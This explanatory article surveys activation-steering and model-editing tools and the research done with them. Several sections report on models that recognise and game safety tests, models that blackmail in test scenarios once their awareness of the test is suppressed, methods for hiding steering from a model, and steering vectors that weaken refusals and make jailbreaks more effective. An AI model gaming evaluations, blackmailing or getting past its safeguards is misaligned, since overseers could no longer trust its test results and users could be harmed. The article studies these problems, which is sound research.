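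NNsight works on the original model as the Transformers library runs it. This preserves the model's exact behaviour, but the parts have different names in different models. For example, a model's layers are at "transformer.h" in GPT-2 and at "model.layers" in Llama (Dumas, 2025, *nnterp*). Updates to Transformers can also break experiments. Since version 4.54, Llama and Qwen layers return their activations directly instead of inside a tuple. Code that took the first item of the tuple could now get the activations for only the first text in a batch, with no error message. According to Dumas, the change caused such bugs in many experiments.

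The nnterp library builds on NNsight by adding common names that work across more than 50 model variants. When it loads a model, it checks, among other things, that activations have the expected shape and that changing them affects the output. These checks caught the 4.54 problem on the first day, although Dumas warns that subtler bugs can get through. The pyvene library lets researchers describe an intervention in a configuration, which they can save and share together with the altered model.

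Researchers now face a less stark choice between common names and the original model. Larson explained in *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026) that the version released that April wraps the original model instead of rebuilding it, and leaves the weights unchanged unless the user asks for the old processing. It supports 48 architectures, compared with about two dozen model families at version 2.0's release. When version 3.0 came out, however, it had no settled way to split a model across several graphics processors, as the largest models require.

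### Steering inside a busy server

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, released vLLM-Lens in April 2026 for models of that size. It is a plug-in for the serving engine vLLM, released under the permissive MIT licence. Researchers had often generated conversations with vLLM and then loaded the same model again in Transformers to examine its activations. The plug-in lets them do both with one running copy of the model.

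The difficulty is that vLLM gains much of its speed by processing many requests together. Suppose that one pass through the model contains five tokens from request A, three from request B and four from request C. A researcher wants to steer A towards politeness, record the activations of B and leave C alone. A single hook that changed the whole batch would spoil B and C. The software's package page, *vLLM-lens*, describes how the plug-in keeps them apart:

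1. The user attaches the instructions to each request, such as a vector, a layer and a strength.
2. The plug-in sends the vectors to the graphics processors and installs its hooks.
3. In every pass, it reads vLLM's own record of where each request begins and ends. It adds the politeness vector to tokens 1 to 5, copies the activations of tokens 6 to 8 and skips tokens 9 to 12.
4. It moves the copies to ordinary memory, compresses them without loss and returns them with the reply to B.

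Every request can therefore have its own vector and strength. A large model may be split across several processors, each holding a slice of every weight matrix. After the processors combine their results, they all have the same activation, so the plug-in has to steer on every processor but needs to record on only one.

To compare speeds, vLLM-Lens's developers generated 1,000 replies with OPT-30B, a model with 30 billion weights, and recorded one layer's activations at every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than plain Transformers, 10.6 times faster than the version of NNsight that runs on vLLM, and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without recording. The developers ran the comparison on the cluster they had tuned vLLM-Lens for, and they expected its lead over NNsight to shrink. In an early test, a newer NNsight version matched vLLM-Lens on one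 processor and took 1.9 times as long on four. The benchmark didn't measure how much steering slows generation.

A second test ran three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing samples.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Graphics processors | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 2 | 1:58 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM-5 | 745 | 20 | 5:43 |
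| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 16 | 4:26 |

Kimi K2.5 took a little over twice as long as Gemma 3 and ran on eight times as many processors, so it used about 18 times the processor time. The times show that a team with a cluster can examine a model with a trillion weights in minutes, but not how well the probes detected lies.

vLLM-Lens trades flexibility for speed. It gives access only to the running sum that passes from layer to layer, so researchers who want to study attention, for instance, have to extend the code or use NNsight or TransformerLens.

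### Does the size of the model matter?

AISI's own research gave it a reason to want larger models. A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested, and evaluation gaming when it behaves differently as a result. In 2026, Read and colleagues at the institute found signs of gaming in GLM-5 and of awareness in Kimi K2.5. They did not find the same in smaller models, so researchers limited to those models could not have studied these behaviours.

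The internal distinction between tests and real use appears in much smaller models. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* describes probes that separate test prompts from real-use prompts in Llama 3.3 70B and classify existing safety tests as tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues examined 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion weights and found that this internal signal grows predictably with model size. However, a model can have the signal without acting on it.

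Besides size, the system prompt is also a plausible cause. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a survey of open-weight models, reports that most hardly ever mentioned being tested. Even in capable models, awareness disappeared once the researchers removed system prompt instructions to reflect on the situation. Mentioning the test may also have little effect on a model's answers. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* reports that the answers of eight large open-weight models, including GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, changed little when researchers added such remarks to the models' written reasoning or removed them. That experiment can't rule out an effect of awareness that a model never puts into words.

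Newer models make the problem more pressing. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research measured evaluation-awareness rates of 60% in Kimi K2.6 and 39% in GLM 5.1, in a test that threatens a model's goals or continued operation.

### Steering as an experiment

Researchers can suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested by subtracting a steering vector that contrasts tests with real use. Suppose the model then resorts to blackmail in 30% of test runs, up from 5% (invented figures). This would show that awareness of the test was restraining the blackmail, but only if the vector weakens that awareness and has no separate effect on blackmail.

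Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind on its closed model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card (the developer's report on the model), as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing one such vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour, and the model mentioned less often that it was being tested. Outsiders couldn't repeat this on Claude, but they could try the method on an open-weight model. UK AISI lists such research among the benefits of open weights, and its Model Transparency team repeated the experiment on GLM-5.

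In *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, Smith reports that the team used a scenario in which the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone, and steered at all layers at once. The team also ran tests of mathematics and software use to check that steering hadn't broken the model. For comparison, it built control vectors from sentences unrelated to safety. One contrasted "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" with the same sentence about the top shelf.

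The bookshelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as the evaluation vector did. Steering towards the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to none, and the model often said that it was in a test. Effects didn't always grow steadily with steering strength. The team still thought that Anthropic had probably detected real gaming, but wanted more evidence. Smith's article, which the outlet labels as AI-generated, gives no exact rates, so it is hard to judge how similar the two vectors' effects were.

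Simple arithmetic helps explain the result. For a small steering vector, the change in a behaviour score is roughly the sum of the vector's entries, each multiplied by the score's sensitivity to the matching entry of the activation. If the sensitivities are (1, 2), an evaluation vector of (2, 1) changes the score by 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. An unrelated vector of (0, 2) also changes it by 0 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 4. A vector needs only some overlap with the directions that affect blackmail to change the blackmail score, and reversing the vector's sign reverses the effect.

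### What is a fair control?

Researchers usually compare a steering vector with random ones. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured how much that comparison proves. They built a vector to reduce sycophancy from 128 pairs of texts and applied it at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, which raised their score by 4.23. They then tried 320 vectors of each of three kinds: fully random vectors, random vectors confined to the eight directions in which activations vary most, and vectors rebuilt from the original pairs with the order of subtraction in each pair chosen by coin flip.

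They adjusted the strength of each vector so that every vector changed the model's predictions on neutral prompts by the same amount. They did this rather than give all vectors the same length because equally long vectors can disturb a model to very different degrees. They measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as the sets become more different.

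| Control vectors | 95% had an effect below | Beat the real vector | Cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Main activation directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Coin-flipped pairs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The last column shows how many controls pointed roughly the same way as the real vector. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost always nearly at a right angle to any given direction, so the real vector can easily outperform it. Vectors along the main activation directions had larger effects for the same disturbance. Differences between real sentences may behave more like these vectors, which would help to explain the bookshelf result.

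The coin-flipped controls have the opposite fault, because they can be too similar to the real vector. Suppose two pairs give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose average is (2, 0). The four possible sign choices give (2, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−2, 0), so one control is the real vector and another is its reverse. In the experiment, all four controls that beat the real vector had cosines above 0.80 with it. These four made it miss the 1% significance threshold that the researchers had fixed in advance, but near copies of a vector are poor evidence that the vector is unspecific. Using more pairs doesn't automatically help, because the control's component along the real vector shrinks at the same rate as the rest of the control. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines along with the result.

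*Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes a steering vector built from 270 pairs of prompts that contrast an automated grader with a human evaluator. In two fictional scenarios, one about murder and one about corporate espionage, steering the model towards the automated grader made its behaviour worse, and steering it towards the human evaluator improved it. In a blackmail scenario, steering towards the automated grader slightly improved the model's behaviour, and steering towards the human evaluator had no effect.

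A reader who posted a replication under *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* split the contrast into two vectors, one meant to capture only who does the grading and the other only the criterion.

| Vector, at strength 0.3 | Power-seeking | Narcissism | Psychopathy | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 21 | 5 | 77 |
| Original | 33 | 30 | 5 | 62 |
| Evaluator only | 42 | 37 | 15 | 68 |
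| Criterion only | 13 | 21 | 2 | 70 |
| Random | 24 | 23 | 2 | 78 |

The two parts moved power-seeking in opposite directions, so the original vector had combined a harmful contrast with a mildly helpful one. The random vector raised power-seeking by 5 points, compared with 14 for the original vector. The reader called the work rushed, and the table has no margins of error.

Mixed contrasts can also mislead researchers about causes. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered GPT-OSS-20B and found that directions associated with sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as directions associated with scheming. A rise in evaluation awareness after steering towards scheming therefore isn't good evidence of a special link between the two.

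A null result is also hard to interpret, because the vector may have failed to suppress awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a particular marker when it treats a prompt as a test. Telling the model in the prompt that this was not an evaluation reduced the marker to near zero on every dataset, while steering reduced it less. The effects of steering also varied between models in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), where steering Qwen3 towards unawareness doubled how often it carried out harmful tasks.

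### Can a model tell that it is being steered?

If a model can detect steering, using steering to hide a test from it may reveal the test. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven chat models to report whether someone had added a vector to their activations and what concept it represented. They made vectors for 500 concepts and added them at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the layers. Half of the detection examples contained a concept vector. The rest had no change, random noise, or a vector paired with a prompt that suggested a different concept.

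After training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the vectors for 121 new concepts and named the right concept in 71.2% of cases. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3%. None of the seven trained models raised a false alarm on unaltered runs. Before training, Qwen had detected 7.9% of the vectors, and all seven models had detected between 0% and about 8%. The experiment shows that models can learn to detect such vectors, but it gives little reason to think that ordinary models of this size can already do so to a useful degree.

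Fonseca Rivera and Africa predicted that detection would depend on a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v),

where Σ is a table of how activations normally vary from prompt to prompt. If the first entry typically varies by 2 and the second by 0.5, the vector (1, 0) has a ratio of 0.5α and the vector (0, 1) a ratio of 2α. The second is four times easier to detect, although both are equally long. In Gemma 2 9B, detection rose from 0% at α = 0.5 to 56% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2.

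The trained models could detect vectors made by other methods if those vectors pointed roughly the same way as the training vectors, but mostly missed them otherwise. The models had learned to recognise a family of vectors rather than tampering in general. So a researcher could avoid detection by using an unfamiliar kind of vector, as long as it still had the intended effect.

Detecting a vector didn't help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, and the steering succeeded more often in all five after detection training. In Gemma, the success rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because strong steering made the untrained models incoherent, and incoherent answers don't count as the targeted wrong answer. Detection training also lowered Gemma's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 82.8% to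 13.0%. That damage may explain some of the lost resistance, so the experiment doesn't settle whether a model with intact abilities could use detection to resist steering.

Someone designing a safety test has to find a steering strength that changes the model's behaviour, keeps its text coherent and is not detected by the model. A small experiment in *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* found that the range of usable strengths was narrower in larger models, but it steered them against plain facts, which may be harder than steering them against a vague impression of being tested. *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* describes a prototype that searches for strengths at which steering works and the model doesn't report it, though whether any exist depends on the model and the concept.

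## Are editing and steering reliable enough to control a deployed model?

A company that edits or steers a model for its customers has to accept the effects in every conversation, including many that nobody tested, whereas a researcher can discard a run that goes wrong. Steering is now fast enough for deployment, at least on a small model, but making it reliable is harder. Standard tests overstated how often edits work. A written prompt usually controls a model at least as well as a steering vector. Steering towards a harmless goal can also make a model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse.

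### Steering inside a serving engine

Libraries built on Transformers, such as EasyEdit2 and AI Steerability 360, are poorly suited to a busy service. According to Xu and colleagues, EasyEdit2 can't process several requests together. They built EasySteer on the serving engine vLLM instead. When vLLM loads a model, EasySteer looks up the model's layer type in a list of known names and wraps every layer in code that works like a hook, so nobody has to rewrite the model's own code. Users can restrict steering to certain tokens or positions, apply several vectors at once, and choose whether clashing vectors add up or one takes priority.

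To measure how much steering slows generation, the EasySteer team had a model with 1.5 billion weights solve mathematics problems on one graphics processor. The table gives tokens per second, with the drop from unsteered vLLM in brackets. Short replies had at most 128 tokens and long ones at most 2,048.

| Steering | Batches, short | Batches, long | One request, short | One request, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
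| None | 10,248 | 7,563 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| One vector, all 28 layers | 8,991 (12.3%) | 7,074 (6.5%) | 53.3 (21.3%) | 56.8 (16.2%) |
| Three vectors, all layers | 8,307 (18.9%) | 6,854 (9.4%) | 44.4 (34.4%) | 52.3 (23.0%) |

A service with many users processes requests in batches, so the smaller losses apply to it. On long replies in batches, EasySteer was 10.8 times faster than the older library pyreft and 22.3 times faster than repeng, mostly because it uses vLLM, which handles batches far better than Transformers. On single long requests, EasySteer was only about twice as fast as pyreft and 1.6 times as fast as repeng.

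Every vector in the speed test consisted of zeros. This made the comparison fair by keeping the replies the same length, but the test therefore timed only the extra computation of applying the vectors. Real steering can also change how much a model writes. In a separate experiment, the team reports that vectors meant to reduce overthinking cut the number of tokens by 40%, which would save far more time than steering adds. A vector that made replies longer would slow the model further.

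A test on one processor also can't show how much overhead steering would add to a model that needs sixteen. The relative overhead might fall as models grow, because adding a vector to an activation of n numbers takes n additions, while multiplying the activation by a square weight matrix takes about n² multiplications. But coordinating the processors might raise it again.

Serving engines save further time by recording a sequence of processor operations once and replaying it, a technique called CUDA graphs. EasySteer's published example code switches this off. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe an IBM plug-in that keeps it on by including the steering step in the recording. They report only a small slowdown but give no figures. A configuration file sets which layers the plug-in changes, with which vector and how strongly, and users can override these settings for a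 single request.

Ko and colleagues argue that providers need a plug-in like this to patch faults while a model keeps running, because taking the model out of service to retrain it would disrupt everyone who depends on it. They also advise developers to change as few internal values as possible, since too many changes slow the engine down.

### Do edits work outside the usual tests?

A permanent edit that only changes existing weights adds no computation when the model runs, but it is unclear whether such edits work. In early comparisons, most methods scored above 90% on EasyEdit's reliability measure, the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) tested whether those scores would hold up in ordinary question answering.

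They assembled 19,249 questions from three widely used collections and used EasyEdit to correct the ones that a model had answered wrongly. They made each edit separately on a fresh copy of the model and scored it in two ways. These are the results for the chat version of Llama 2 7B:

| Method | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M (corrected fine-tuning) | 100.0% | 61.1% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% |
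| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| WISE (stores edits in a side memory) | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% |
| Average | 96.8% | 38.5% |

The average over three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters also fell on the older ZsRE questions, from 95.6% to 43.8%, so the new questions were not the main cause of the drop.

One cause was teacher forcing, in which the test software gives the model the correct earlier words of an answer before scoring each next word. Suppose the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the edited model's first word is "Albert". In ordinary use, it would probably continue with "Einstein". With teacher forcing, the software counts one miss, replaces "Albert" with "Wilhelm" and has the model predict the next word. Given "Wilhelm" and then "Wilhelm Conrad", the model may well get the rest right. It would then score two words out of three, even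 though its answer in ordinary use would have been wrong.

The usual test also stopped the model as soon as its answer was as long as the correct one, which hid anything that came afterwards. One edited model gave Röntgen's name and then kept repeating it. Another correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. In the realistic test, the model wrote until it produced a stop signal, such as a full stop or a line break, and another language model judged the whole answer. This test also put task instructions before the question, as many applications do, and gave no credit for partly correct answers.

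Yang and colleagues then varied these conditions one at a time, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 questions. For ROME, with no instructions before the question, removing teacher forcing lowered the score only from 98.5% to 96.7%, while removing the cut-off and letting the answer run to its natural end lowered it from 95.4% to 47.8%. With instructions, removing teacher forcing lowered the score from 93.0% to 85.1%, and removing the cut-off lowered it from 78.3% to 55.6%. Across five methods, each tested with and without instructions, the cut-off inflated the score more than teacher forcing did in nine of the ten cases. The two comparisons used different scoring rules, so the sizes of the drops aren't directly comparable, but the cut-off was clearly the larger problem.

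In many of the failed cases behind these low scores, the edit had taught the model the right answer but not to stop after giving it. That may be easier to fix than an edit that fails to teach the answer, and Yang and colleagues name reliable stopping as a goal for future methods. In these cases, a company using today's methods would still get a wrong or garbled reply. GRACE is also sensitive to changes in the prompt. Adding instructions before the question lowered its score from 99.8% to 41.2%, even when the rest of the usual test was unchanged.

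The study's models date from 2023 and 2024. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* found that classic methods did unexpectedly well on newer models, so 38.5% may be too low for current ones. It is still a better guide to deployment than the older scores near 100%, because customers' software doesn't have the right answer in advance.

### What happens after a thousand edits?

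Facts change, so a company that relies on editing would have to edit the same model repeatedly. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 corrections, one after another, to each of the three models, and then asked each model about all 1,000.

| Method | New answers, realistic test | Locality, realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 22.9–53.1% | 0.4–20.4% |
| WISE | 6.0–19.5% | 0.3–18.4% |
| GRACE | 1.5–2.2% | 100% |
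| ROME | 0.1% | 0–2.8% |
| MEMIT | 0–0.2% | 0% |
| MEND | 0% | 0% |

The ranges cover the three models, except that MEND doesn't work with Llama 3. Locality again measures whether the model still answers unrelated questions as it should. FT-M kept the most new answers but badly damaged the rest of the model's knowledge. GRACE left that knowledge intact and hardly ever gave the new answers. The average success rate was 9.3%, and only about 3% without FT-M. (The paper's text gives 9.3% as the average without FT-M, but its own table produces that figure only when FT-M is included.)

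The small side effects of individual edits add up. Suppose each edit shifts the stored value of an unrelated fact by 1% of its original size, in a random direction. After 1,000 edits, the typical shift is √1,000 × 1%, or about 32%. If all the edits push the same way, the shift is ten times the original value. Later edits can also overwrite earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to add 100 facts to Llama 3 in five groups of 20, success on the first group fell sharply as later groups were added, and the later groups had lower success even when first added.

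Some methods work better when the edits are made together. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, as its designers intended, while FT-M did best with one edit at a time. No setting reached 30% on Llama 3 after 1,000 edits. Whenever a fact changes, a company could go back to the original weights and apply all its edits in one batch, but that wouldn't get it past 30%. It could also leave the weights alone and put current facts into the prompt. Yang and colleagues didn't test that option, though they concede that it may answer questions better.

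### Steering compared with a written prompt

Steering has to compete with prompting too, because a prompt is cheaper and anyone can read it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the two on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model received an ordinary instruction and had to work the concept into its reply. Another language model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

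score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c).

Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give a combined score of 1.2. If any of the three is zero, the combined score is zero, so even a fluent reply gets a zero if it ignores the user's question. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and tested the best one on the other half.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
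| LoReFT (trained changes to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

These scores are averages over the two layers tested in each model. The difference of averages, the simple kind of steering vector from the politeness example, scored less than a quarter as much as a prompt on the larger model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and each feature can serve as a steering vector. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it works by changing activations, and EasySteer offers it as a steering method. If LoReFT counts as steering, the best steering method matched prompting on the smaller model and fell well behind it on the larger one.

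*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) disputes part of this result. Using labelled examples to choose and name the features brought sparse autoencoders almost level with LoRA on the same benchmark. That is a large improvement, but LoRA scored well below prompting.

The simple vectors were much better at recognising concepts than at producing them. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method distinguished texts that contained a concept from texts that didn't. Difference of averages scored 0.942, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, and a prompted model scored 0.929. A vector that steers a deployed model poorly can therefore still be useful for monitoring it.

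A more specific target makes steering harder. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, used EasyEdit2 to test 72 concepts at three levels of detail. A broad target might be to express autonomy. A narrower one is to do so by stressing the speaker's own choices, and the narrowest is to use the word "self-authored". The scoring resembles that of AxBench, but on a scale from 0 to 4. For Gemma 2 9B, averaging the scores in the paper's main table gives:

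| Method | Broad goal | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference of averages | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS (trained steering vector) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Steering did as well as a simple prompt on broad goals, and roughly as well on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On those two models, prompting was clearly better than steering once the prompt included three examples. When the reply had to contain particular words, the simple vector did not work and the trained vector's score fell by over a third. Unlike a prompt, which can state the required words, a vector has to make them likely indirectly.

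The gap between this result and AxBench's suggests that how well steering works depends heavily on the goal. AxBench's concepts come from automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, which tend to concern particular words more than general traits. That would put simple steering at a disadvantage. A company that wants a warmer tone has more reason to try steering than one that needs a legal notice in every reply.

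Results also depend on whether the model chooses an answer or writes its own. In EasySteer's tests, a vector for truthfulness raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 50.6% to 62.7% on multiple-choice questions, but only from 43.5% to 45.3% when the model had to write its answers. Customers mostly want written answers, so the smaller gain is more relevant.

### What stronger steering costs

If steering has too little effect, the obvious remedy is to increase its strength. Xu and colleagues, in *Why Steering Works*, separated the benefit of doing so from the damage. They took pairs of answers to the same question, one showing a trait and one its opposite, and assumed that

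P(a₊) = U × R and P(a₋) = U × (1 − R).

P(a₊) and P(a₋) are the probabilities that the model gives each answer, U is the probability of a usable reply, and R is the share of usable replies that show the trait. Adding the two equations gives U = P(a₊) + P(a₋), so R = P(a₊)/U.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.10 with weak steering, so U is 0.40 and R is 0.75. If stronger steering changes them to 0.18 and 0.02, R rises to 0.90 but U falls to 0.20. The trait is now more common among usable replies, but usable replies are half as likely, and the probability of a usable reply with the trait has fallen from 0.30 to 0.18. The method simplifies by treating the two written answers as if they stood for all usable replies.

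Scaling LoRA adapters or fine-tuned weights up or down produced the same pattern as scaling steering vectors, so changing the weights doesn't avoid the trade-off. In AxBench, increasing the strength of any steering method also made the model worse at following instructions.

Steered text can also be fluent and on topic but still unacceptable. In an EasySteer demonstration, a user asked the model to comfort Alice, whose dog had died. With a happiness vector added, the model generated condolences and then described the loss as a joyful occasion. The vector worked as intended, but it could not adjust to the situation.

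### How harmless goals can weaken refusal

Some side effects appear only when someone makes a harmful request. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) used harmless examples to build two vectors, each for a goal that a developer might have good reason to pursue. One made models more willing to help, and the other made them reply in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. They applied both to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B.

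The helpfulness vector cut Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised Llama 2's share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%. The team then gave the models 400 harmful requests from a standard benchmark and used a separate classifier to judge the replies. The helpfulness vector raised Llama 3's share of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised Llama 2's from 0% to 11.5%.

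The JSON result is more surprising because a file format has nothing to do with safety. The researchers built the helpfulness vector by contrasting compliant replies with refusals, so it unsurprisingly reduces refusals in general.

Steering also made jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, more effective. An automated jailbreak method succeeded on Llama 2 in 77% of cases without steering, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the helpfulness vector. Steering also raised the success rates of two other methods, but those tests used only 50 requests each, so the smallest increase, from 10% to 14%, amounts to two extra harmful answers.

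Steering seems to weaken refusals mainly by changing the first few words of a reply. Xiong and colleagues found that it changed the models' predictions most at the start, where a chat model normally begins either an apology or an answer. A reply that opens with JSON code doesn't begin with an apology, and the model tends to continue in the way it began. If that explanation is right, a prompt asking for JSON might weaken refusals too. The main experiments compare steered models with unsteered ones, so they don't show whether steering weakens refusals more than prompting does.

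Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for a wider range of traits, including sycophancy, openness and a tendency to hallucinate, on six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. On 100 harmful requests without a jailbreak, steering usually changed the share of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points. The average change over all traits and steering strengths was 1.5 to 4.2 points, depending on the model. With simple jailbreaks, some vectors raised the share by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50.

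The trait a steering vector represented was a poor guide to its effect on safety. For example, a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made models safer. Li and colleagues found that the effect was much better predicted by how far the vector pointed along a direction in the model's activations that earlier research had associated with refusing. In five of the six models, under one type of jailbreak, the correlation between this overlap and the change in harmful answers was between −0.92 and −0.95. Vectors that pointed along the refusal direction led to fewer harmful answers, and vectors that pointed against it led to more. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B, showed no such relationship.

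Li and colleagues then tried to make the vectors safer by removing the overlap:

v⊥ = v − (v·r)r.

Here r is the refusal direction, rescaled to length one, and v·r is the overlap, calculated like the earlier politeness scores. If r is (1, 0) and v is (−0.5, 2), the overlap is −0.5 and the corrected vector is (0, 2). The overlap is a useful warning sign, but removing it typically reduced the effect on harmful answers by only 15% to 25%. Refusal may depend on several directions, and later layers may restore part of what the correction removes.

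A vector that makes a model refuse more can do harm too. In the Qwen models, a vector that pointed along the refusal direction also sharply increased refusals of innocent requests, so a service that applied it for safety would turn away ordinary customers.

Both audits used fairly small models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to the best current models. Within the Qwen family, though, larger models were generally more sensitive to the overlap, so the results give no reason to expect the problem to disappear with size. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating the safety tests on the steered model before release and whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. In preliminary tests, they also found that adding harmful prompts to the examples used to build the helpfulness vector reduced the damage while keeping the benefit.

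### Steering only when needed

Much of the damage comes from adding the same vector to every token of every reply. Conditional steering is meant to avoid this by first checking whether a change is needed. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several versions meant to make models refuse harmful requests without affecting harmless ones. CAST uses the activations to determine whether to steer, AdaSteer adjusts the strength, and SafeSwitch uses a probe to turn steering on. AlphaSteer learns a change that depends on the input and is meant to have almost no effect on harmless requests.

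Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, make the decision separately for each token. They compute a score ρ, which shows how far the token's activation h lies along a steering direction v of length one, and compare it with a threshold m. If ρ is at least m, the token stays as it is. If ρ is lower, one of their methods moves the activation to a fixed target score s:

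h′ = h + (s − ρ)v.

The other method reflects the score across the threshold:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v.

In the politeness example, the activation (0, 1) had a score of 0.45 and (2, 2) had 2.68. With a threshold of 1.5, both methods leave (2, 2) unchanged. The target method, with s = 2.5, raises the score of (0, 1) to 2.5, and the mirror method, with α = 1, raises it to 2.55. The methods differ more when a token is just below the threshold. For example, the target method raises a score of 1.4 to 2.5, while the mirror method raises it only to 1.6.

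Herbster and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B, which are larger than the models in most steering studies. They used system prompts that told the model to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering. Conditional steering worked about as well as adding a fixed vector to every token, did less harm to the model's other abilities, and led to less repetition in long conversations. The mirror method was the safest. The target method damaged Llama's general abilities when it steered towards honesty, because many neutral tokens fell near or below the threshold and the method changed them unnecessarily.

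The honesty vector also worked in situations it wasn't built for. These are the results for Llama:

| Test | No steering | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty under pressure to lie | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Honesty after fine-tuning on risky financial advice | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Wins for the honest side in a deception game | 49% | 95% | 80% |

These results are among the best for steering as a form of control. Herbster and colleagues think earlier studies such as AxBench found weaker effects largely because they used less suitable examples and layers. In their own five-turn conversations, steering made a model instructed to deflect about as honest as an unsteered model instructed to report truthfully. Steering therefore did no better than an honesty prompt, though it had to work against a dishonest one. The researchers leave refusal for future work, so it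 is unclear whether their methods would prevent the loss of safeguards that Xiong and colleagues found.

Other recent methods steer more selectively. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adjusts the strength for each input and layer, and reports less toxic text and better general performance than CAST, AlphaSteer or MERA. *FineSteer* (2026) checks whether an input needs steering, then builds a vector to suit it. It reports a 7.6% improvement over Llama 3 on TruthfulQA, with little loss of general usefulness.

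*GAPS* (2026) adjusts individual numbers within an activation. It skips those that carry little information about the trait and changes each of the others only if its current value looks more typical of the unwanted behaviour. For example, if a number averages 4 in rude texts and 1 in polite ones, with the same spread, the method would change a value of 3 but not a value of 2.

All these methods depend on recognising when to act. If a check wrongly steers 1% of harmless requests, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would alter 10,000 of its replies. Harmful requests that the check misses are not steered. Conditional steering can reduce side effects considerably, but a company would need to measure both kinds of error on its own traffic.

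### Does anyone steer a model in production?

The toolkits' developers have deployment in mind. Xu and colleagues call EasySteer "production-ready", Xiong and colleagues describe steering by model developers as a common deployment setting, and Ko and colleagues wrote vLLM Hook for service providers. But none of them names a company that steers a model its customers use. A company could be doing so without announcing it.

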